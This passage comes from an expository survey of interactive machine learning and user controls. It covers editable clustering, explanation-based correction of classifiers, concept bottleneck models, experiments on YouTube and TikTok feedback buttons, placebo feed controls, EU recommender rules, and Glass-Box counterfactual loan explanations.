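*iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015), the interactive version, lets people change these descriptions. Its interface has one row per group, showing the prototype, its features and the other members. The user can mark a feature as important or unimportant, or make another item the prototype. After each edit, she chooses "somewhat confident" or "very confident", which determines how much the data can override her edit.

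Suppose she marks colour as important for the first group. The model then reconciles this with the data in three steps.

1. **It records the edit.** If she is very confident, colour becomes important for that group and stays so during the update. If she is only somewhat confident, the model raises the prior probability that colour is important, which starts at 0.8.
2. **It moves the groups towards the edit.** Every item with the prototype's colour has its colour assigned to the first group. All other assignments become random. This gives the sampler a starting point near the arrangement she asked for.
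3. **It fits the groups to the data again.** Gibbs sampling redraws the assignments. After a "somewhat confident" edit it also redraws the important features, so the data can reverse her choice.

If the data reverse a user's edit, the interface displays a message about the conflict and prompts her to repeat the edit with high confidence. Even a "very confident" edit doesn't guarantee the groups she has in mind. Kim gives the example of a user who marks film length as important when the films don't divide well by length. The model will keep length as an important feature, but the groups may still look wrong to her, and the interface then describes the discrepancy.

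### Coloured shapes and programming homework

In the first evaluation, 24 people worked with shapes that varied in form, pattern and sometimes colour. Each data set had several groupings that were equally good by the model's own measure. Participants first stated how they wanted to group the shapes, then rated one of the model's groupings, edited it and rated the result. Agreement with their stated preference rose significantly in all eight versions of the task.

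This shows that the controls work, but the test was easy to pass. The first grouping was chosen arbitrarily from equally good ones, so it often had no reason to match what the person wanted, and people then rated a grouping they had adjusted themselves. The reported z values are also all about 6.1, but the signed-rank test that Kim and colleagues used cannot give a value above √24, or about 4.9, for 24 pairs of ratings. Either the analysis used more than one pair per person or the figures contain an error.

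The second evaluation used programming homework. A program called OverCode first gave variables that behaved alike the same name, so that two students' solutions didn't look different just because one had written "total" and the other "res". In a pilot study, three teachers wrote grading rubrics and comments. They liked having prototypes to start from, but a single solution that didn't fit its group confused them, and they wanted to work with the structure of the code, not just keywords.

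Twelve teachers took part in the full study, which covered 554 solutions from 48 assignments. They had ten minutes per assignment to list the different approaches students had taken. They were instructed not to group or grade anything, although Kim presents the system as a way to help teachers group assignments. Half the time they could edit prototypes and keywords, and the other half they could only press a button for a new, ready-made grouping.

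The teachers preferred the editable version and said it better helped them explore the full range of solutions (p < 0.001). They did not report being significantly more productive (p = 0.09) or seeing significantly more types of solution (p = 0.35). Kim reports the teachers' opinions but not how many approaches they found, so we can't tell from the study whether editing made them better at the task. One teacher had fewer insights with the button but was more confident in them, and another said it "forced me to look through all the different solution groups".

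### Penalising a neural network for the wrong reasons

EluciDebug and the case model have parts that a person can read and edit directly. Most users can't interpret a neural network's parameters, so they need another way to correct it.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a medical model that shows why such corrections are worth making. The model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk, when they were actually at greater risk. These patients had done better in the training data because hospitals had given them better care, so more data from the same hospitals would have reinforced the mistake.

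Their solution is to train the network on a mask as well as on labels. The mask A has a 1 wherever a person has marked a feature of an example as irrelevant and a 0 everywhere else. During training, the network adjusts its parameters θ to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the examples, d their features, k the possible classes and i the parameters. The first term is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability ŷ. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters. The middle term is new. Its derivative, called an input gradient, measures how quickly the network's output would change if feature d changed slightly. The term penalizes any such sensitivity, but only for features with a 1 in the mask.

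The strength λ₁ was usually 1,000. At that strength, a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.02 would add 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct class a probability of 67%. Ross and colleagues recommend a strength that makes the first two terms roughly equal. If it is far too high, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor way to choose the strength, because that data may contain the same misleading feature.

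The method was tested on images of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square added in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained normally classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. The same network reaches 96% on digits without the squares. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy returned to about that level.

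Masks can work even when few examples have them. On a simpler set of coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, 5% of the total, to make the network switch from one rule to another. When every training step included marked images, 50 were enough. But no users took part in any of these tests. The researchers had planted the misleading features themselves and knew exactly where to put the masks.

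### Asking a person during training

A person who doesn't know in advance what is misleading the model has to discover it from an explanation. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) propose explanatory interactive learning for this purpose. Their system, CAIPI, chooses an unlabelled example that should be informative and shows the user its prediction and the words or pixels that contributed most to it. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If only the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.

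CAIPI turns those marks into new training examples, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. Each is a copy of the original with the same label but an irrelevant part replaced, for instance by random pixels. If the corner of a picture varies while the label stays the same, the corner becomes less useful for predicting the label. This method works with any classifier, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty needs one with gradients.

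Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Accuracy on the test images was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample for each training image. With more than one, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. A simulated user made the corrections, marking every irrelevant part without mistakes. Real users would presumably do worse, and few would mark tens of thousands of pictures.

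The outcome also depended on the model. On a task where two different rules fitted all the labels, counterexamples clearly steered one classifier towards the intended rule. Even perfect counterexamples had little effect on another classifier, whose training did not favour rules that depend on only a few pixels.

In a separate test of trust, seventeen students watched a program learn to classify tiny black-and-white images over five rounds, without correcting it. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the right rule. The figure was 65% when the explanations gradually came to highlight the right pixels, and 12% when they kept highlighting the wrong ones. The program's predictions were identical in all three cases, so the students were responding to the explanations.

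That is a reasonable response if the explanations are accurate. CAIPI gets them from LIME, a method that hides parts of an input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. Because LIME samples at random, it can give different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it chose most often. Ross and colleagues found a more serious failure when they mixed flower measurements into a breast cancer data set. Their network relied on the flower measurements, but LIME picked out only a cancer measurement, so a user who saw that explanation would have found nothing to correct.

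*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) applies explanatory interactive learning, including counterexamples, to deep networks. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites Teso's warning that explanations added after the fact can be fragile and unfaithful. Teso recommends networks that produce their explanations as part of making the prediction.

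### Editing the concepts in between

Concept bottleneck models are built in this way. They first predict a set of concepts that people have names for, then use only those concepts to predict the result:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray x, the concepts ĉ might include joint narrowing and bone spurs, and ŷ would grade the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the model missed a bone spur, she can correct that entry in ĉ, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues popularised the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), where correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade (the root mean squared error) from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

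In the notation R(x, θ, s), the corrected concept is a setting s, and the image x and parameters θ stay the same. The correction takes effect at once and cannot damage the model's predictions for other patients, but the model will miss the same kind of bone spur in the next X-ray. An edit in EluciDebug or a mask in Ross and colleagues' method carries over to later cases, so it can also make those predictions worse.

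How much a correction helps is hard to predict from a model's accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares models in which f, the function that predicts grades from concepts, is linear with models in which it is nonlinear. Before any correction, both kinds predicted concepts and grades about equally well, but corrections helped the linear ones less.

The two parts can also learn separately or together. When they learn separately, f trains on the true concepts, so a corrected value is the kind of input it was trained on. When they learn together, f trains on the probabilities that g produces. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tests ways of choosing corrections with both arrangements and reports similar results.

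By 2025, some researchers were using language models to generate the concepts, and others were adding concepts to a network after training, which avoids having to build the model around them from the start. But *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that the field lacks a principled way to make corrections once a model is in use, and cites a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. A longer list of generated concepts also makes correction harder for users, who have to know which concepts are worth checking and which they are able to judge.

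### Corrections that cause trouble elsewhere

The edit to "hockey" fixed one message and made another slightly worse. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied this problem in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* with people who chose which words a sentiment classifier should use. On average, their edits did not improve the classifier and could make it worse on new text. People react to the mistake they see, and a word that explains that mistake may be a poor guide to other text.

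EluciDebug's users did improve their classifiers, but the classifiers had started from only ten messages, so a person who knew both sports could easily add useful information. The interface also partly protected users against local thinking. After every edit, arrows showed how the totals in each folder and the confidence of each prediction had changed, and a grey background marked messages that had switched folders. Users could therefore notice when an edit harmed messages already in the program and undo it, but they couldn't see how it would affect messages that had yet to arrive.

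A second danger is that users correct the model using evidence it has already counted. For example, the display might show that "hockey" is common in the sports folder, and a user might raise the word's importance for that reason. The word's three occurrences in the training messages then count twice, once in F and once in p. If they were a coincidence, her edit gives them more weight, as if she had separate knowledge that the word mattered.

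Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2018), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose a statistical correction for double counting. Their system assumes that a user's answer combines what she already knew with what the display has shown her, and it tries to recover what she already knew. If her answer amounts to eight occurrences and the display accounts for three of them, the system should add only five. In a study with 48 people, this correction improved predictions. It assumes that users combine the two sources sensibly. Hiding the data from the user would also prevent double counting, but then she could not see what needs correcting.

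Groupings are harder to edit safely than classifiers, because there may be no right answer to check against. In *User Ex Machina*, Crisan and Correll (2021) simulated common user actions on topic models, which group documents by the words they share. These actions had effects of widely varying size and often made the model worse, in ways a user would find hard to judge. The interactive case model could well behave similarly, since its second step randomises every assignment the edit doesn't cover, which may change a group the user was happy with. Crisan and Correll suggest that interfaces show how sensitive the result is to an edit, for example by displaying several alternative outcomes.

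### Feedback and trust

SMILY's pathologists trusted the system more when they could correct it, as designers often expect. But in an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), people who gave feedback to a simulated system for detecting objects in images trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, even when its accuracy improved in response. One possible reason is that looking for errors to correct makes them more memorable. The pathologists, by contrast, used their controls to get better results for the case in front of them and were not asked to keep track of errors.

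Explanations create a demand for controls, so removing the controls is not an obvious solution. Kulesza and colleagues predicted that people would become frustrated if they could see what was wrong but couldn't fix it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations without a chance to give feedback were frustrating when the model was of lower quality. The results for a better model suggested that a system should ask for detailed feedback only if it also explains its predictions. Participants expected the model to improve over time whether or not they had given any feedback.

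These findings are compatible, since one experiment measured trust and the other mainly frustration and expectations. Losing trust can also be justified, as it was for Teso and Kersting's students, who saw a program keep highlighting the wrong pixels. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had less reason to lose trust, because theirs fell even when the system was improving.

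## Controls on recommendation feeds and whether they work

EluciDebug showed its users which predictions had changed after each edit, but a video feed doesn't show what changed after someone presses "Not interested." The feed would have had different videos on the next visit anyway, so the user can't tell which ones the button kept out. Researchers outside the platforms have therefore had to measure the effects of these buttons by experiment. Two teams studied the same YouTube button, using data collected within a few months of each other. One found that it prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and the other found that it removed 88%. Both figures can be right, because the teams pressed the button under very different conditions.

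### How a platform builds a feed

A large platform has too many videos to examine them all whenever somebody opens the app, so it chooses them in stages. A fast search first retrieves a set of candidates, often the nearest neighbours of an embedding that summarises what the user has watched. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as whether they would finish it, like it or share it, and combines these predictions into a score. Finally, rules remove anything the user has blocked and order the rest, mostly by score.

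The predictions use explicit signals, such as likes, and implicit ones, such as how long someone watches before scrolling on. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, cite earlier research in which following an account and watch time had the greatest influence on TikTok's feed. In its documentation, TikTok advises people who want to curate their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". Such a feed treats all viewing as feedback, including viewing that the user regrets, whereas SMILY's sliders had no effect until a pathologist moved them.

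Platforms don't publish exactly how their controls connect to these stages, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Control | Where it acts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Block a channel | The final filter | Similar videos from other channels |
| "Not interested" | The record of behaviour behind the predictions | Videos on a topic the user has watched a great deal |
| Topic setting | Retrieval, scoring or both | Videos that the platform has filed under another topic |
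| Request in plain language | The same stages, after a language model has interpreted the words | Videos that fit the platform's interpretation but not the user's meaning |

### Why one press may change little

Suppose a platform scores each topic by the user's past behaviour. She has watched V fitness videos, on average a fraction f of the way through, and has pressed "Not interested" on n others. Each press counts as one more video, with a value of −1:

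score = (fV − n) / (V + n)

She has watched 40 fitness videos, on average 80% of the way through, and her score for cooking is 0.700 throughout.

| What she has done | Calculation | Fitness score | Topic at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the 40 videos | 32 / 40 | 0.800 | Fitness |
| Pressed "Not interested" once | 31 / 41 | 0.756 | Fitness |
| Pressed it three times | 29 / 43 | 0.674 | Cooking |
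| Then watched four more fitness videos to the end | 33 / 47 | 0.702 | Fitness |

The first press lowers the score, but fitness stays at the top, so the user may conclude that the button is broken. Moving cooking ahead takes three presses, and watching four videos to the end undoes them. The same button has a much larger effect when the history is shorter. If she had watched only five fitness videos, one press would have lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.5.

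Where the recommendation appears can also matter. When a video is already playing, the platform has good evidence of what the user wants right then. If matching the current video added 0.3 to a topic's score, fitness would still rank first beside a fitness video after three presses, with a score of 0.974. Blocking one fitness channel would remove its videos whatever their scores, but it would not change the topic's score, and videos from other fitness channels could replace them.

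A real platform may give a button press far more weight than a view. If one press counted as much as ten videos, it would immediately lower the fitness score to 0.44. Nobody outside the company knows the weight, so outsiders have to measure the effect.

### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

The largest measurement comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) asked volunteers to install RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. For people who agreed to donate their data, the extension recorded each press of the button and every video that YouTube recommended afterwards.

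The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of several groups, which determined what the button did. In four of the groups, pressing it sent YouTube a different message: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In a fifth group, the button did nothing. Mozilla compares this group to patients who receive a placebo in a medical trial. Participants in this group had also found a video they didn't want more of, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have done without the message.

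Mozilla's *Quantitative study* uses data from 22,722 people and about 568 million recommendations, covering 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022. Only 6,147 of those people rejected any videos, and they rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each.

To decide which later recommendations were unwanted, Ricks and McCrosky paired every rejected video with each video that YouTube recommended afterwards, and called the pair a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. For example, if someone rejected a vaccine-sceptical video and YouTube then recommended a cat video and another vaccine-sceptical video, the pair with the cat video would be acceptable and the other would be bad. Twenty-four research assistants from Exeter judged 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the remaining pairs, about 163 million.

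Mozilla's *Does this button work?* summarizes the findings and gives the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented. Tubefilter (2022), an online video news site, reports most of the underlying rates but describes them as shares of participants when they are shares of pairs.

| Message sent to YouTube | Rate of bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | |
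| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | about 22% (calculated from the share prevented) | 43% |

The share prevented is the drop from the placebo rate, divided by the placebo rate. For the watch history, that is (39 − 28) / 39, or 28%, which matches Mozilla's 29% apart from rounding.

The rates in the middle column are much higher than a typical user would experience. They come from pairs that the assistants reviewed, and for most of the project Mozilla deliberately included many pairs that its model rated as likely to be bad. Across all pairs, the model's estimate for the placebo group was about 2.3%. The comparison between groups should still be valid, as Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* argues, but the rates don't mean that two in five recommendations were unwanted. Participants received about 25,000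 recommendations each on average, so even a 1% rate would mean 250 videos.

One participant removed a video from their watch history that told a medical story about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended the grandmother's story again, along with dozens of videos with nearly identical titles.

The channel button can be tested more strictly because nobody has to judge whether videos are similar. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to about 0.1%. A simple filter would have reduced it to zero, and the figure was no closer to zero when Mozilla counted only the first week. Some participants may have searched for the channel and watched it again, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case. The button also reduced recommendations of similar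 videos from other channels, so it seems to affect the predictions as well as filter the channel.

Ricks and McCrosky note that the two more effective controls resemble instructions, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" express a preference that YouTube can weigh against other things. According to MIT Technology Review (2022), they speculate that YouTube prioritizes watch time over satisfaction. The scoring example shows how this priority could produce their results, but their data aren't enough to establish that it did.

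YouTube objected that the report ignored how its systems work. In a statement to The Verge, quoted by 9to5Google, a spokesperson said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is fair to part of the method, since Mozilla counted a similar video as a failure even if the button was meant to apply to only one video. Mozilla concedes that a single press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic for good, but answers that YouTube offers no other tools for the purpose and recommends these. The objection doesn't explain why a channel returned after a user had asked not to see it.

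### Simulated users who keep pressing

Mozilla's volunteers were free to reject a video and then watch three more like it, or to use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) removed these complications by using "sock puppets", scripts that operate real accounts. Each script first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, from channels on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. The topic then took up more of the account's homepage, though never more than half.

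Each script then repeated a single action meant to get rid of the topic. Some disliked videos they had watched, some deleted those videos from the history, and some watched neutral news. Others looked for a recommended video from the topic's channels each time the homepage loaded and repeated one response to it, which was pressing "Not interested", pressing "Don't recommend channel", or opening the video and disliking it. Control accounts only refreshed the page.

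The "Not interested" button, which Mozilla had ranked last, worked best. It significantly reduced unwanted recommendations on all four topics, by 88% on average.

The scoring example suggests why. Liu and colleagues' scripts kept pressing on a single topic and watched nothing else, so n grew while V stayed the same. Mozilla's participants each rejected about five videos over up to seven months, on any mix of topics, and kept watching. The scripts also had short histories with only one strong interest to undo. Their 88% is best read as what persistent pressing can achieve when nothing counteracts it, and Mozilla's 11% as what occasional pressing achieves in ordinary use.

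"Not interested" worked better than "Don't recommend channel", possibly for a similar reason. Each topic covered many channels, which a user would have to block one at a time.

Neither team had much success with the recommendations beside a video. None of the scripts' strategies significantly reduced recommendations on the topic there, though watching videos on the topic had not increased them much either. Mozilla found that feedback had less effect in the sidebar than on the homepage. It suggests that this is because YouTube can use what the user is watching at that moment and gives less weight to earlier feedback.

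### Finding the button

An effective control is of little use to people who don't know about it. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% had never noticed the "Not interested" button. Among those who had, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, below "Don't recommend channel", the reverse of the ranking in the scripted tests. On TikTok, the equivalent button is in the "Share" menu, or appears when the user presses and holds a video.

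Mozilla tested whether people would give more feedback on YouTube recommendations if they had a one-click button. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks. People whose extension displayed the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 in a group whose extension did not. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data too noisy. Among participants who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was clearly significant.

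### Cloned accounts on TikTok

A feed is hard to test because little stays fixed. In the notation R(x, θ, s), the user's history is part of the input x and grows with every video, the platform may retrain θ at any time, and new videos arrive constantly. Liu and colleagues used control accounts to deal with this, and Kaplan and colleagues went further and copied accounts.

The researchers first created a TikTok account that searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the feed and watched only those on the topic. They then replayed the account's network traffic from those 200 videos to give new accounts the same viewing history. TikTok's algorithm treated these copies alike, so the researchers could make them behave differently and attribute any difference in their feeds to the behaviour.

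For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything within two seconds. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". Both approaches reduced the topic's share of the feed, and marking usually reduced it more than skipping did. Watching each video first made this a demanding test of the button, so someone who presses it at once might see a larger effect.

In the last 200 videos, one copy of each kind of account resumed watching the topic while the other kept rejecting or skipping it. The topic came to dominate the feeds of many of the accounts that resumed watching. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", and it happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting. Five runs per topic are enough to detect a large difference but not to explain why betting differed.

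How much the relapse counts against TikTok depends on what a rejection should mean. Watching every cooking video to the end is a strong signal of interest, and a feed that didn't respond to it would also be unresponsive to its user. The comparison shows that renewed viewing brings the topic back, but testing whether the earlier rejections had any lasting effect would require comparing these accounts with others that started watching the topic without ever having rejected it. Weak user control is most worrying for people who can't easily stop watching what they would rather not see. Kaplan and colleagues chose fitness and betting partly for this reason, since fitness videos can lead to content that glorifies eating disorders, and betting can be addictive.

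### Controls that do nothing

Satisfaction may be an unreliable test of whether a control works, although platforms and designers often use it. In an experiment reported in *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018), participants browsed a Twitter feed with a slider labelled as a control for the popularity of the posts. For some of them, the slider put the feed in random order, yet they were still more satisfied than people with no slider, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When posts didn't fit the setting they had chosen, participants easily found reasons to think they did.

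A larger experiment by some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 people in the United States browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Each group had either a working popularity slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points when converted to the seven-point scale, and it was very probably below 0.45. A follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users, on their own feeds, also found little effect.

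The original slider may have had a real but unintended benefit. Participants in 2018 saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider let them see others, whatever order they came in. In 2025 participants could keep scrolling instead. If so, part of the 2018 result wasn't a placebo effect, but Hsu and colleagues couldn't test every difference between the two studies.

Hsu and colleagues tested several explanations for why a fake control might please people. The swap button barely raised satisfaction, so clicking alone doesn't seem to be enough. A randomly ordered feed without a slider was no more satisfying than a chronological one, and an unused slider made no difference either. Satisfaction rose slightly only among people who used a slider, working or fake, because they felt more in control. Using the fake one raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The average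 effect was tiny because fewer than a third of the people who had a slider in the main experiment used it. They conclude that the most promising explanation is that people who expect a setting to improve the feed tend to see an improvement.

Despite the smaller effect, satisfaction is still not evidence that a control works, because it depends on both what is in the feed and what the user believes she has done to it. If a working slider and a fake one get similar ratings, a designer can't use ratings to determine which she has built. Dissatisfaction doesn't show that a control has failed, either. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that in Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of people saw no change after trying to control their recommendations, 23% had mixed results and 27.6% said that the unwanted videos stopped. Someone in the position of the fitness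 viewer, whose score fell from 0.800 to 0.756, would have reported no change even though the press had an effect. A test has to count what appears in the feed and compare it with what would have appeared without the control. Mozilla's placebo group and the cloned accounts made this comparison possible.

### Topic settings and the European rules

All the buttons above are reactive, because users have to see an unwanted video before they can reject it. In 2022 Mozilla urged YouTube to let people say directly what does and doesn't interest them. Meta introduced such a control, "Your Algorithm", for Instagram's short videos in December 2025. It lists the topics Instagram has inferred from users' activity and lets them ask for more or less of each, or type in a topic of their own.

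In the scoring example, such a setting would let the user change the fitness score itself instead of pressing a button until the average falls. It also shows her what the platform has concluded about her, which "Not interested" never does. That narrows the gulf of evaluation, but a list of topics only describes the feed. A platform could update the list at once and the recommendations slowly or hardly at all, and Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that some users would feel more in control regardless. Kaplan and colleagues' method would be a good way to test whether the setting changes the recommendations. A researcher would copy an account, turn a topic down on one copy only, and count the videos on that topic in both feeds. If she kept watching the topic on both copies, the counts would show whether the platform gives more weight to the stated preference or to viewing time.

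In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the part of the interface where the ordering applies. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, such as a feed of followed accounts in chronological order.

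Neither article sets a standard for how effective a "Not interested" button must be. A platform could comply with Article 38 by offering a chronological feed, without improving the buttons on its personalised feed. Users could then choose between a feed that doesn't use their behaviour and one they can correct only slowly.

The duty does have some force when a platform makes the alternative feed hard to keep. In October 2025, after a complaint by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. The apps had been returning to the personalised feed when users closed them or moved to another section.

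## Asking for a different explanation

In Glass-Box, the credit system that Sokol and Flach built, a user's feedback changes the explanation of a loan decision, but not the decision itself. She can ask for reasons that leave out her age, or for reasons that involve her savings.

Glass-Box explains decisions through counterfactuals, which show what the model would have decided if the input had been different. In an example from Sokol and Flach's *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*, a rejected applicant learns that he would have got the loan if he had been a skilled employee.

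### Questioning a loan decision

The underlying model is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which gives the decision. Sokol and Flach trained the tree on a public set of German credit records. A path through a small tree is easy to follow, but in a large tree it is a long list of conditions. Sokol and Flach argue that such a list explains little because it doesn't single out the conditions that mattered.

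The device is a box built from a Google voice kit, with a web page for people who would rather type. Entering 13 personal details by voice took too long, so users scan a card to take the role of one of ten fictional applicants. They can then change the details, for example by saying "I am 27 years old, not 45", and question the decision.

| Question | What Glass-Box returns |
|---|---|
| "Why?" | The shortest counterfactual |
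| "Why despite my age?" | A counterfactual that doesn't mention age |
| "Why given my age?" | A counterfactual that does mention age |
| "What if I were 30?" | The tree's decision for the changed applicant |

Users can combine "given" and "despite" in one question. If they repeat a question, Glass-Box goes through the remaining counterfactuals from shortest to longest.

### Finding a counterfactual

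*Glass-Box* (Sokol and Flach, 2018) describes each leaf by the yes-or-no answers that lead to it. It compares the applicant's leaf with every leaf that gives the opposite decision and counts the answers that differ. A question that appears on only one of the two paths adds nothing to the count.

Suppose an applicant asks for £836, has £50 in savings and does unskilled work. A small decision tree first checks whether an applicant has more than £100 in savings. If not, it approves loans up to £663 and refuses larger ones. If so, it approves any loan for a skilled worker, but only loans up to £663 for an unskilled one. The tree refuses this application, but would have approved it if it had reached any of three other leaves.

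| Leaf | Conditions | Answers that differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Savings up to £100, loan up to £663 | Loan | 1 |
| B | Savings over £100, skilled work | Savings | 1 |
| C | Savings over £100, unskilled work, loan up to £663 | Savings and loan | 2 |

"Why?" can lead to leaf A, which shows that the applicant would have got the loan if he had asked for £663 or less. "Why despite the loan amount?" rules out A and C and leaves B. The distance to B is misleadingly short because his own path doesn't include a check on his work. He would need a skilled job as well as more savings, so a system using this distance also has to check each leaf against the applicant's details.

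Most other models have no leaves to compare. For models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) treat the search as an optimisation problem. They look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the output the user wanted, and λ sets how much reaching y′ matters. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature usually varies.

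That scaling can determine which explanation the user sees. Suppose either a loan £173 smaller or savings £51 larger would change the decision. If loans typically vary by £500 and savings by £100, the distances are 0.35 and 0.51, so the user sees the loan change. If savings typically vary by £200, their distance falls to 0.26 and the user sees the savings change instead. The What-If Tool displays the most similar real data point with a different prediction, rather than an invented applicant.

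### What the counterfactuals uncovered

The example of the applicant who asked for £836 comes from a real decision tree, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions* (Sokol and Flach, 2019). The tree would have accepted a request for £663 or less, or for between £883 and £1,285, so he could have got the loan by asking for more. In another case, having no savings account was better than having a modest amount in one. In a third, a female applicant would have had a different outcome if she had been male.

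Sokol and Flach labelled some features as protected, so users can also ask "Is the decision fair?" Glass-Box then looks for a counterfactual that depends on a protected feature and reports unfair treatment if it finds one.

These explanations describe the tree and don't establish what makes somebody a good borrower. An applicant who closes a savings account to meet the tree's criteria has not become more likely to repay. Each explanation also reveals at least one of the tree's exact thresholds, so a person who asks enough questions could game the model or reconstruct it.

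### Seventeen people's reactions

Sokol and Flach collected informal comments from six experts at an AI conference and eleven visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations, unlike the default one, told them what they wanted to know. Some found the voice slow and switched to reading. Participants worried most often that they could not argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. Those who raised this wanted something closer to EluciDebug, where a user's objection can change the model.

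Users also tended to apply the explanation of one decision to similar applicants, although a small change in the details can lead to a different leaf. They could check such a guess with a "What if?" question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) addresses this tendency more directly, using conversational guidance to correct interpretations that go beyond an explanation's scope.

This evidence is thin because Sokol and Flach approached only people who had shown an interest in the device, and nobody tested whether the explanations improved their understanding. The 2018 demonstration paper announced a questionnaire that would compare counterfactuals with the tree, but the 2020 article reports only the informal comments. For later studies, Sokol and Flach recommend having a hidden person act as the interface, so that faulty speech recognition doesn't affect the results.

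### Filtering reasons and testing the model

Glass-Box is hard to classify because a user's question can change either the display or the input. In the notation R(x, θ, s), "Why despite my age?" changes the display settings s, so the user sees a different selection of reasons while the applicant x and the parameters θ stay fixed. This fits the 2022 description of feedback that filters what a system shows. "What if my income were higher?" changes x and runs the tree again, which makes it a hypothesis test if the user has predicted the answer.

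The filter can also serve as a test. A woman who suspects that her sex counted against her can ask "Why given my sex?" If Glass-Box returns a counterfactual that changes only her sex, she was right about her own application. Finding none is also informative, because the search covers every leaf of the tree. A user who says "I am 27, not 45" changes x in the same way as one who asks "What if I were 27?", but may only be correcting a mistake on the card rather than testing the model.

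### Turning questions into operations

Glass-Box answers a few kinds of question about one applicant at a time. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes freely worded questions about individuals or whole groups. For example, a user can ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30 and how those predictions would change if the patients' body mass index rose by 10.

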